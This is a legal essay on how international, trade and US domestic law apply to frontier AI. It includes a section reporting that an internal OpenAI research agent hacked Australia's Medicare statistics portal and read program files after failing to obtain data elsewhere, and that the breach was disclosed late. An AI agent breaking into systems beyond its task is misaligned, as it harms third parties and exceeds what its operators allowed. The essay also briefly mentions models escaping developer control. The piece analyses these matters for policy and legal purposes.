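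Druzin and colleagues start from the precautionary principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration on environment and development states that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Small island states relied on this idea in the climate negotiations of the early 1990s, where their representative said, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." Because later treaties on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety also use the principle, Druzin and colleagues conclude that it has become a general principle of international law and applies to AI.

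Druzin and colleagues then connect the principle to the right to life, which binds nearly every state. In General Comment 36, the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, interprets that right as requiring states to respond to reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including those from private companies. The Committee says a state can breach this duty even if nobody dies. On this view, a host state has to assess the dangers of AI development and regulate its licensing, operation and supervision. Druzin and colleagues would go further and keep AI products off the market until developers understood the products' potential adverse effects.

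There are good objections to most of these steps. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general or customary principle, and some scholars think it applies only to the environment. The climate opinion treats precaution as part of due diligence, but only for environmental harm. In *Pulp Mills* the Court also did not accept that precaution reverses the burden of proof, so existing law gives little support to the proposal that developers must first prove their products safe.

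The human rights cases that Druzin and colleagues cite are weaker precedents than they first appear. They cite a judgment against Turkey over a methane explosion that killed 39 people at a rubbish tip in Istanbul. Two years earlier, an expert report had warned the authorities of an explosion at that very site. They also cite a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders who faced rising seas within 10 to 15 years. The Human Rights Committee considered that future threat but found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act. A government accused of ignoring extinction risk would also argue that it still had time to act.

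Critics also argue that precaution ignores the downsides of regulation. The American law professor John McGinnis contrasts the certain benefits of AI with a risk on which there is no consensus. If strict rules delayed new medicines and a million people died as a result, whether the rules were justified would depend heavily on the size of that risk.

- If the chance of extinction is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss among 8 billion people is 8 million lives. The rules save more lives than they cost if they remove more than an eighth of the risk.
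- If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is 80,000 lives. The rules cost more than they save even if they remove the risk completely.

Nobody can say which figure is nearer the truth, and the calculation leaves out future generations, whose loss many people would consider the worst part of extinction. Druzin and colleagues point out that even Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, accepts a version of it for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. That is a good argument for regulating, but it does not show that states have already bound themselves to do so. Even if they had, each would still have wide freedom to choose its measures, and could pass a modest reporting law and claim to have complied.

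Precaution has much firmer support as a justification for a state that wants to act than as a duty to act. WTO judges have accepted that a government protecting health may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. But a restriction on AI would still have to comply with trade treaties. The right to life probably also requires a host state to find out how serious the danger is. A government that refused to study credible warnings would have trouble showing any diligence.

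### Treaties that already apply

States have accepted more definite duties about weapons. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, which the United States and China have both joined, each party must take "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the development of biological weapons on its territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to make it a crime for people and companies under its jurisdiction to do what the treaty forbids states to do. A 2004 Security Council resolution requires every UN member to have effective laws against terrorists and other private groups that try to make such weapons.

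None of these texts mentions AI models. Most governments implement them by criminalizing the weapons and controlling dangerous germs and chemicals, which was a reasonable reading for decades. But the duty to "prevent" is open-ended. If a government's own testers found that a model could guide an amateur through the hardest steps of making a pathogen, and the government let the developer publish the weights, other parties could argue that restricting publication had become a necessary measure. This argument is stronger than a general appeal to precaution because the duty is explicit and the government would know about a specific danger. The duty would still be difficult to enforce, because the biological treaty, unlike the chemical one, has no international inspectorate.

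A different duty applies when armed forces adopt AI. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to check whether a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, would break international law. The United States has not joined the protocol but carries out such reviews as a matter of policy. Coco and Dias explain that a state must repeat the review when a modification changes how a weapon functions. This is manageable for a missile, but if a language model helps to choose targets and its developer updates it every few weeks, military lawyers have to decide which updates require a new review. The duty falls only on the state, so a developer that sells the military a general model has no obligation under the protocol to review it.

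When a government uses AI in its own cyber operations, attribution is simple and the ordinary limits apply. The government may not use force or coerce another state in matters that state is free to decide, such as its elections. States disagree about operations that involve neither force nor coercion. France says an intrusion into another state's systems can violate that state's sovereignty, while Britain denies that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace. Spying by itself is not clearly unlawful, so a government that used an AI agent to copy another government's files might not break any rule that both governments accept.

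### The Medicare portal

*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then hacked into the statistics portal of another, Services Australia, and retrieved files that *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) describes as public and non-public.

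OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or passwords, or deleted anything.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI took another 29 days to email Services Australia. It used an address meant for tips from the public, and staff there did not notice the message for almost 36 hours. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, reports that the delay angered Australian officials.

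Australia could not easily claim that the United States itself had hacked the portal. OpenAI is a private company, and the published timeline contains no sign that American officials requested or directed the task. Even if a federal agency had commissioned the research, the United States could reply that it had asked only for a study of medical spending.

A claim that the United States failed to prevent the breach is more plausible, but Australia would have to prove several things:

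- **A binding duty.** The United States denies that a general due diligence obligation exists, so Australia would have to establish the rule before it could apply it.
- **Knowledge.** OpenAI's own security team seems to have learned of the breach only weeks later. Australia would need evidence that American officials had earlier warnings about agents that hacked outside systems, and that these were specific enough to require action.
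- **A reasonable measure that the United States failed to take.** It could have required developers to restrict what agents can do on the open internet during tests. The United States would point to its computer crime laws and to the investigation that the FTC opened in September.
- **Causation.** Lawyers at Mondaq's *ICJ issues landmark opinion on climate change* note that the Court requires a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the wrong and the injury. A rule that developers must report breaches within 72 hours of discovering them would have cut the 29-day delay to three days, but it would not have prevented the breach or shortened the 54 days before it.
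- **Significant harm, under the no-harm rule.** Australia had to investigate and repair the portal, but its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, has called the direct effects minor. The *Corfu Channel* rule has no such threshold, though Australia would then have to show that the intrusion violated one of its rights.

The United States could also argue that the portal's security flaw contributed to the damage, which can reduce compensation. Based on the public evidence, Australia would probably lose a claim over the June breach.

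The United States would find it harder to defend itself against a claim over a similar breach in 2027. American officials now know that an agent on an ordinary research task can hack a foreign government. The FTC's investigation helps to show diligence, but it also helps to prove that officials knew of the risk. If the United States then did nothing and another agent disabled a hospital, Australia could point to a specific warning and serious harm, and its case would be much closer to *Corfu Channel*.

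### Who can complain, and where

Australia is the only state that the Medicare breach injured, so it is the natural claimant. Other states could complain only about the breach of a duty owed to all states. Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* explains that the Court treated the duty to protect the climate as one of these. When such a duty is breached, an uninjured state can demand an end to the breach and guarantees that it will not recur, but it cannot claim compensation for itself, as Mondaq points out. A duty to prevent an AI catastrophe, if one exists, would also be owed to all states because the danger would cross borders, but a duty to protect one government's website would not.

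Finding a court is more difficult. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute between states only if both have consented, either in advance or for the particular case. The United States withdrew its general consent in 1985, while Nicaragua's case against it was under way, and in 1986 it vetoed a Security Council resolution urging it to comply with the judgment. Australia still accepts the Court's jurisdiction in general, but this does not let it sue a country that has not consented. A state that wins may also wait a long time to be paid. Albania did not settle its debt to Britain over the *Corfu Channel* case until the 1990s.

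Human rights bodies offer another route, mainly for individuals. They usually require the victim to be within the jurisdiction of the state that broke the duty. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has interpreted this requirement broadly for cross-border environmental damage. The European Court of Human Rights was stricter in 2024, when it refused to hear young Portuguese people's climate claims against 32 countries other than their own. The United States does not accept individual complaints under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and argues that the treaty protects only people on its own territory.

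Australia could instead take countermeasures, such as suspending an obligation it owes to the United States. Countermeasures have to be proportionate, and if Australia were wrong about the breach, it would itself be breaking the law. The UN General Assembly could also ask the Court for an advisory opinion on AI, which needs no state's consent. An opinion could settle whether due diligence applies to AI developers, but it would not be binding. The Court's climate opinion came more than two years after the request.

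Violations are also hard to prove because the developer holds most of the evidence. Australia learned of the breach only because OpenAI searched its own records and reported it. The Court can draw inferences when a state controls the evidence, as it did with Albania, but a government may know little about what happens on a private company's servers. It is therefore harder to prove that a host state knew of a danger if it collects few incident reports, although if the state could easily have found out, its ignorance should count against it when the Court assesses its diligence.

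None of these rules imposes a direct duty on the developer. Druzin and colleagues concede that international human rights law does not yet oblige companies even to take precautions against extinction. Australia's most practical remedy is its own law. According to Information Age, the breach has strengthened the government's case for the AI safety legislation it plans to introduce in 2027. Such a statute could require any developer that serves Australian customers to report a breach within days, and fine it for failing to do so, without Australia having to prove anything about the United States.

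## Checking an AI rule against trade and investment treaties

A government that regulates foreign developers through its own law has to check any new rule against its trade treaties, which limit what it may demand of foreign products and suppliers. A rule that breaks a trade treaty usually stays in force at home, but other governments can challenge it and may eventually raise tariffs in response.

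Suppose Canada bars the sale of any frontier model whose developer refuses to give government inspectors access to its weights, and an American developer refuses. Canada's lawyers would have to check the rule against the country's obligations under the World Trade Organization (WTO), the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) and the CPTPP, a Pacific trade pact whose members include Japan and the UK.

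### Is the model a good or a service?

The WTO's rules for goods are in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which deals with product rules and inspections. Services fall under a separate agreement, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). It requires a country to open its market and treat foreign suppliers no worse than local ones only in the sectors that country has listed.

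A warehouse robot with a model inside is a good, and online access to a chatbot is a service. Downloaded weights are harder to classify. They resemble the boxed software that shops used to sell, but nothing physical crosses the border, and WTO members have disagreed since the 1990s about whether downloads are goods or services.

Some newer treaties avoid the argument over whether something delivered digitally is a good or a service. The EU-UK trade agreement, whose digital chapters are in Travers Smith's *Digital Trade*, treats electronic transmissions as services. The USMCA's digital chapter, in Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, protects "digital products" such as computer programs from discrimination without classifying them as either.

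A WTO ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions lapsed in March 2026 for the first time since 1998, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). A government that wants to tax a downloaded AI model at the border now has to decide what kind of import it is. Canada still could not tax an American model this way, because the USMCA has its own ban on such duties.

If the model is a service, Canada has probably made a trade commitment that covers it. Most rich countries made commitments on computer services in the 1990s, and an old commitment can cover new technology. In 2009, the WTO's Appellate Body held that China's commitment on distributing sound recordings included music sold online, although China said it had meant only physical recordings.

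A country that has listed a sector generally may not impose quotas on it. In 2005 the Appellate Body treated an American ban on online gambling as a quota of zero. Canada's rule is easier to defend, because any developer can sell its model once it lets the inspectors in.

### Discrimination, necessity and standards

WTO law permits strict rules more readily than unequal ones. The United States banned clove cigarettes, which came mostly from Indonesia, but not menthol cigarettes, which were mostly American. It lost a WTO case over this in 2012 because both kinds attract young smokers. Canada would have a similar problem if it limited the inspection rule to models above a training computation threshold set just high enough to exempt the Canadian developer Cohere. It would need evidence that the risk rises at that threshold.

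The technical barriers agreement also prohibits rules that restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim. The complaining country normally has to propose a less restrictive measure that would work as well. The United States would probably suggest testing the model through its ordinary online interface. It could cite *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025), which argues that examining a system's code often reveals little because people can assess the system only in use.

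Canada could answer that inspectors with access to the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, to find out what a thief could do with it. That is a good reason to inspect a model whose weights might leak, and a stronger one if the developer plans to publish them. But it does not justify taking a copy if inspectors can do the same work on the developer's premises. Demanding a copy would then restrict trade more than necessary, and it would create another place from which someone could steal the weights.

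Canada can choose how much risk to accept. A case that Canada lost in 2001 established this. Canada exported asbestos, and it argued that France could protect workers by controlling how they used asbestos instead of banning it. The WTO Appellate Body upheld the ban because controlled use would not achieve the level of protection France had chosen. But the evidence that asbestos causes cancer was strong, and Canada would have much less evidence about how often an uninspected model leads to a disaster.

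Governments must also base technical rules on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate. When the EU reserved the name "sardines" for a single species, Peru challenged the rule and won in 2002 because an international food standard let it sell another species as "Peruvian sardines". No comparable standard covers how inspectors should examine weights, and ISO/IEC 42001 only covers how a company manages its AI. If a standards body later adopted a test that used only online access, Canada would have to use it or be ready to defend its reasons for demanding more. Developers with seats on the standards committees could therefore limit what governments can ask of them.

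Several countries have given up some of this freedom in bilateral deals with the United States. *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), by the American technology industry group CCIA, compares ten of these deals. Most of the partners promise to admit American goods without additional conformity checks if the goods meet US or international standards. If Indonesia copied Canada's rule, it would have trouble applying the rule to an American robot.

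A rule that breaches the GATT or GATS can still be justified under an exception, such as the one for measures necessary to protect human life, if the government applies the rule even-handedly. In the gambling case, the Appellate Body accepted that the American ban on remote betting protected public morals. The defence still failed because the United States had not shown that the ban also applied to domestic companies that took bets on horse races. Canada would risk the same result if it inspected foreign models but accepted Canadian developers' statements about theirs without checking.

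### What source-code clauses forbid

Some newer treaties contain a source-code clause, which bars governments from demanding a program's source code (the text its programmers wrote) as a condition of market access. Exporters wanted these clauses because a government could pass the code to a local competitor. The CPTPP's version is in Open Rights Group's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership*.

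| | What a government may not demand | What it may still do |
|---|---|---|
| **USMCA, Article 19.16** | Source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of importing, distributing, selling or using the software | Order access for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, with safeguards against disclosure |
| **CPTPP, Article 14.17** | Source code of mass-market software, on the same conditions | Demand code used for critical infrastructure; require changes to code so that it complies with the law |
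| **EU-UK agreement, Article 207** | Source code, whether or not as a condition of sale | Enforce orders from courts, competition authorities and regulators that protect the public safety of users online; rely on general and security exceptions when certifying software |

If weights count as source code, Canada's rule appears to breach the USMCA unless the exception for regulators applies. Public Citizen (2025), an American campaign group, argues that this exception is too narrow because regulators may be unable to justify a specific investigation until they have seen the code. The criticism is fair, but the exception also lists inspections and examinations, which regulators can carry out before any accident. Canada would have a better case if its inspectors opened a separate file on each model than if the law required every developer to hand over its weights automatically. The exception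 covers access by a regulatory body, so a private evaluator would probably have to work for the regulator to see the weights.

The CPTPP has no similar exception for investigations. Canada would have to argue that a Japanese developer's model was not mass-market software, or rely on the treaty's general exceptions. A chatbot with millions of subscribers is clearly mass-market, while a model built for one bank is not.

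The British government would have a different problem if it adopted the rule and a French developer refused access. The exception for regulators concerns the safety of "users online", but an epidemic created with a model's help could kill people who never used the model. Britain could instead present the inspection as a certification procedure and rely on the general exceptions. The EU's AI Act already gives the Commission a similar power to request access to general-purpose models, including their source code, in order to evaluate them.

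### Are weights source code?

None of the three clauses mentions model weights. *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026), by the trade compliance association ICPA, found no completed panel report on the USMCA's digital chapter, so lawyers have to work from the chapter's text.

**Weights** are numbers, which programmers cannot read as instructions. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a study of American free-speech law, compares them to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. This supports Canada's view that weights fall outside the clauses. The developer would reply that the clauses exist to protect valuable secrets, and that its weights are worth far more than the short program that runs them. It could also cite the USMCA's broad definition of an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps" taken to solve a problem, but the treaty protects only algorithms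 expressed in source code. A panel would probably agree with Canada, since treaty interpretation starts with the ordinary meaning of the words.

**Training code** is plainly source code, but the USMCA may protect it less than developers expect. The treaty bars a government from demanding a program's source code as a condition of selling *that* program or a product that contains it. A developer sells the model but keeps the training program, so Canada could argue that it may demand the training code before it allows the model on sale. Britain could not use this argument against the French developer, because the EU-UK clause covers demands for source code whether or not they are a condition of sale.

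**Evaluation access** means letting inspectors ask the model questions and record its answers. It reveals no source code, so none of the clauses should prevent it. If Canada wanted to avoid the dispute, it could require evaluation access from everyone and ask for the weights only when a test gave a specific reason for concern. Inspectors might then miss a danger that the tests could not reveal.

### The American change of position

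The United States promoted source-code clauses for years, but in October 2023 USTR, the US trade representative's office, withdrew its support for proposals on source code and data flows at the WTO. It said that countries needed "enough policy space" to debate these subjects at home. Lawder (2023), in *US drops digital trade demands at WTO*, reported that the aim was to give Congress room to regulate large technology companies. The decision did not change the USMCA, so the United States could still enforce that agreement's source-code clause against Canada.

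The WTO talks produced an agreement without a source-code clause. DFAT's *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (2026) reports that 66 WTO members, including Canada, China and the EU, adopted interim arrangements on 28 March 2026 to bring it into force. It needs 45 acceptances to take effect, which members hope to reach by mid-2027. The agreement is not yet part of WTO law because the full membership could not agree to add it. Kanth reports that the United States did not join. Canada's inspection rule is unlikely to conflict with the agreement, which mostly covers matters such as electronic signatures, consumer protection and customs duties.

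The second Trump administration has returned to protecting American technology through bilateral deals. Under an October 2025 agreement, Malaysia may not compel American companies to transfer proprietary knowledge, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Malaysia signed Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025). "Proprietary knowledge" describes model weights much better than "source code" does. The agreement's status is unclear. WTO Center's *Malaysia is the first country to cancel the US tariff agreement* reported that Malaysia had withdrawn, but CCIA still listed the deal in August 2026.

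The USMCA came up for review on 1 July 2026. Canada and Mexico wanted to extend it, but the United States "did not agree to renew the USMCA in its current form", according to White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026). The agreement remains in force until 2036, with a review every year unless the three countries extend it. Article 19.16 has not changed. ICPA suggests that a side letter could eventually distinguish weights from source code, but in October it had found no government proposal to do so. In early December the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said an interim deal could be reached at the G20 summit, according to EconoTimes' *Greer Says Interim U.S.-Canada-Mexico Trade Deal Could Be Reached at G20* (2026).

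### The security exception

Canada might also call its inspection rule a security measure. Under Article XXI of the GATT, a member may take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must relate to nuclear materials, arms or military supplies, or be taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". Governments long disputed whether a panel could review such a claim.

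*Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019) was the first WTO ruling on the subject. Ukraine complained that Russia had stopped Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory to reach Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia argued that the panel had no power to judge its security decisions. The panel disagreed and decided for itself whether there was an emergency, which it described as armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability affecting a state. Relations between Russia and Ukraine after 2014 clearly qualified. The panel let Russia judge what measures were necessary, as long as they were not implausible as a response to the emergency, and Russia won.

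The United States lost when it used the same exception to defend its 2018 tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium. It argued that cheap imports were weakening industries its military needed. In December 2022 a panel found that a worldwide surplus of steel and aluminium was not grave enough to be an emergency in international relations. The United States rejected the ruling and said it would not remove the tariffs.

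On this reasoning, the possibility that a model might one day help a terrorist is probably not an emergency. Canada's claim would be much stronger after an attack, or if intelligence showed that a hostile state was using a particular model to prepare one. Canada could more easily defend its rule under the USMCA and CPTPP, because their security exceptions also cover what a member considers necessary but contain no list of circumstances.

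### Export controls on chips and models

The security exception is more important for export controls, because the GATT generally forbids members from banning exports of goods or restricting them through licences. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and China began a WTO dispute over the restrictions that December. The United States replied that the WTO is not the place to decide national security questions.

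If a panel did decide, the United States could argue that the exception covers goods that supply a military "directly or indirectly", and that the chips that train a chatbot can also train a system that selects targets. It could also call its rivalry with China an emergency, but that argument is weaker. Another panel rejected a similar claim over Hong Kong in 2022, partly because ordinary relations had largely continued.

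The US government has also made its own case harder to argue. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the proceeds. A panel might reasonably ask how that payment reduces the danger from the chips. The government could answer that it still withholds the best chips and checks the buyers.

China's draft export controls of October 2026 cover 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use them through websites and programming interfaces. Much of the draft may fall outside WTO law, because the GATT covers goods and the GATS mainly protects foreign companies selling services in China, rather than foreigners buying technology from it. The GATT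 would apply to a computing cluster shipped with a model installed, because the cluster would be a good.

China would then need an exception. It lost a case over rare earth metals in 2014. It had claimed that its export quotas conserved a scarce resource, but it had not shown that it restricted its own industry in the same way. Preventing misuse, one of the stated aims of the AI controls, is easier to defend, because a developer cannot recall a copy installed abroad. The argument would be weaker if Chinese companies could obtain the same model without any checks.

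### What a WTO ruling is worth

A country that loses before a panel can appeal to the Appellate Body, but that body has been unable to hear new cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of judges. If the country appeals anyway, the panel's report has no binding force until someone hears the appeal. Lawyers call this "appealing into the void", and the United States did it with the steel ruling in January 2023.

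Canada, China, the EU, Japan and the UK are among the WTO members that have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves. The United States has not. If Japan won a case against the inspection rule, Canada would therefore have to comply or face authorised retaliation. If the United States won the same case, Canada could block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which cannot hear appeals because all its seats are vacant.

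Even a binding ruling does not compensate for past losses. Suppose the rule costs Japanese developers $400 million a year and the case takes three years. Canada would owe nothing for the $1.2 billion they had already lost. If Canada then kept the rule, Japan could restrict Canadian trade by roughly $400 million a year.

In practice, American tariffs are a bigger threat to Canada than a panel ruling. In June 2025, during trade talks with the United States, Canada announced that it would scrap its digital services tax, although no panel had ruled on the tax. ICPA calls this a major precedent for forcing a repeal without a formal case. The new bilateral deals let the United States act on its own finding that a partner has broken its promises. For example, if consultations with Bangladesh fail, the United States may restore its earlier tariff rate on that country.

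### Could a developer claim compensation for a halt?

Only governments can bring WTO cases, but many investment treaties let a foreign company claim compensation from a state before an international tribunal. The company must come from a country that has such a treaty with the state it is suing, and it must have an investment in that state. An American developer that serves Canadians from computers in California probably has no investment in Canada. Even if it built a data centre there, it could not use the USMCA, which does not let American investors bring new claims of this kind against Canada. A Japanese company that owned the same data centre could bring a claim under the CPTPP.

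Companies cannot safely change their nationality to gain treaty protection once they can foresee a dispute. Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company before Australia required plain cigarette packets, and then sued under Hong Kong's investment treaty with Australia. In 2015 the tribunal dismissed the case as an abuse of rights, because the dispute had been foreseeable when the company reorganised.

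The inspection rule alone would rarely justify compensation. The developer could keep selling if it let the inspectors in, and tribunals usually accept even-handed rules that protect the public. In 2016, for example, Philip Morris lost a claim against Uruguay, which had required large health warnings and limited each cigarette brand to one version.

A forced halt is more serious. Suppose Canada stops all large training runs for six months, and a Japanese-owned data centre worth $4 billion normally earns $1 billion a year from them. The data centre would lose at most $500 million, or an eighth of its value, and less if it could rent its computers to other customers. Its owner might call this indirect expropriation, meaning that the state has destroyed the value of an investment without formally taking it. Tribunals generally require a nearly total and lasting loss, so the claim would probably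 fail. Under the CPTPP, even-handed measures to protect safety are also not indirect expropriation except in rare circumstances.

The owner would have a better claim if the ban were permanent, particularly if the building were useless for anything else, or if the halt broke a government promise. Governments compete for data centres with tax breaks and cheap electricity, and a minister who guaranteed in writing ten years of unrestricted training could make a later halt very expensive. Canada could still invoke the treaty's security exception, which the owner would have trouble challenging if the halt followed a real attack.

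Germany's nuclear phase-out shows how much a state may pay when it reverses a policy. In 2010 Germany extended the working lives of its nuclear plants, and in 2011, after the Fukushima disaster, it set dates for closing them all. Vattenfall, a Swedish state-owned energy company, brought an investment claim, and German courts heard separate cases. In 2021 Germany agreed to a settlement paying four companies about €2.4 billion, including about €1.4 billion for Vattenfall. No tribunal had decided that the phase-out broke the investment treaty.

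## Testing governance proposals against the law already in force

A government or group of developers that wants to restrain frontier AI can check its plan against existing law before committing to it. This means identifying what the plan requires, which rules conflict with it, which support it and what version would be lawful. Five current proposals from AI companies, members of Congress and researchers make good test cases. None had become law by early December 2026.

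### A private slowdown with outside checks

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Rep. Whitesides's office, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

Frontier AI companies could agree on a maximum rate of progress without waiting for the government, and hire an evaluator to check that everyone keeps to it. American and European competition law would probably block this, because it is an agreement between competitors to limit output.

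The plan survives if a legislature imposes the limit instead. Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement, and a company does not make an agreement with its rivals by obeying a statute. In *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), the Supreme Court rejected landlords' argument that a city's rent ceilings were price-fixing, because the city had imposed them on its own.

The government has to set the limit itself. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down a California scheme under which wine producers set resale prices and the state enforced them without review. A state law that told AI developers to choose a speed limit together, and then enforced whatever they chose, would have the same defect. Congress has more freedom because it can override its own antitrust statutes, but it would need to do so clearly.

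Informal government encouragement does not exempt companies from competition law either. In the 1930s American oil companies agreed to buy surplus petrol to support its price, and later argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that even that would give them no immunity. The case matters now because the White House is regulating AI partly by request. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Each developer can safely do so alone. If developers also agreed with each other to release nothing their auditors objected to, the White House's deadline would probably not protect them from liability.

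The closest thing to a lawful coordinated slowdown is in the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". All developers would then slow down without having made an agreement with each other. The drawback is that most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

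### Mandatory testing and the power to block a model

Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments should regulate frontier models much as they regulate aircraft. Outside experts would test each model, and officials could block or reverse the release of one that failed. In June, Anthropic (2026) published a framework with the details. OpenAI had released its own blueprint eight days earlier, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that evaluators could not block a release under OpenAI's plan.

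Anthropic then circulated a draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

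A separate bill that senators were working on would create a duty to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophes and let the government block unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Under one option, the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). The Senate talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

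| Proposal | Who tests | Who can block a model | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's draft** | Private evaluators, who certify themselves | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | Anthropic promised in October to rewrite its wording on state law |
| **Senate draft** | In dispute | The government, with a right of challenge in court | Talks stalled in September with no published text |
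| **FRONTIER Act** | Private evaluators with a federal licence | The commerce secretary | In the House; revised by early December |
| **MONITOR Act** | Independent evaluators | The government, which must approve each release | New Senate bill, early December |
| **SAFE AI Act** | Government staff inside the companies | The commerce secretary | House discussion draft, early December |

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then has to start again.

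No existing statute stops Congress from creating a power to block models, and federal agencies already approve new drugs and aircraft designs, but the Constitution limits how such a power could work. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress, so a president who blocked models without a statute could face a similar challenge. In 1936 the Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set hours and wages for the rest. Giving a private evaluator the final word on a competitor's product would invite the same objection, which is a good reason to leave the decision to officials or judges. A developer that wants to publish its weights might also argue that a ban restricts its speech.

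The harder choice is whether the government or a court should act first. The July version of the FRONTIER Act let the commerce secretary act first. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes a provisional order that lasts 45 days and a final one that lasts 90, which the secretary can renew only on a fresh finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge before it could stop anything. For imminent risks, Anthropic's June framework had suggested temporary measures that would lapse unless a court upheld them.

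*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not mention the harm from leaving the model in use. Judges normally weigh the public interest before granting such an order, so they would probably consider that harm anyway, but the one-sided wording would give the developer an argument.

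Penalties also need checking against the money at stake. The July FRONTIER Act set a maximum fine of $10 million per violation per day for defying an order, or up to $900 million for one violation that continued for 90 days. A model that earned $20 million a day would bring in $1.8 billion over the same period, so the threat of prosecution for wilful violations would matter more than the fine.

### When federal law overrides state law

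The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk to include only harm "arising from a single incident". A model that contributed to 40 deaths in each of three attacks would not qualify based on those deaths alone, nor would a chatbot that harmed its users one at a time. Those victims would depend on ordinary lawsuits under state law, which a federal statute can end, sometimes without mentioning them.

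The US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. Congress can override state law expressly, and a court can also find an override when the two conflict. Lawyers call both preemption. Two Supreme Court cases show how much the wording matters:

- **Medical devices.** A balloon catheter burst during Charles Riegel's heart surgery. The federal statute barred states from adding their own "requirements" for approved devices. In 2008 the Court held that a duty enforced through damages is a requirement, so the claims failed.
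- **Medicines.** Diana Levine, a musician, lost her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug. Federal regulators had approved the drug's warnings, but the statute had no similar clause for prescription drugs. In 2009 the Court upheld her award.

A clause that preserves lawsuits helps, but it may not save all of them. In 2000 the Supreme Court rejected a claim that a 1987 Honda should have had an airbag, even though the car safety statute preserved such claims. The federal regulator had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of protection, and the lawsuit would have removed that choice. If the Commerce Department deliberately let AI developers choose between two safeguards, a victim might not be able to sue a developer for leaving out the other.

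The July FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. It preserved general laws, so the Raines could still have sued over their son's death. A person injured in an epidemic would have had more trouble arguing that the developer was careless not to commission a second audit, since the developer could call that a new auditing duty. An earlier House draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years but spared laws on use and deployment, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

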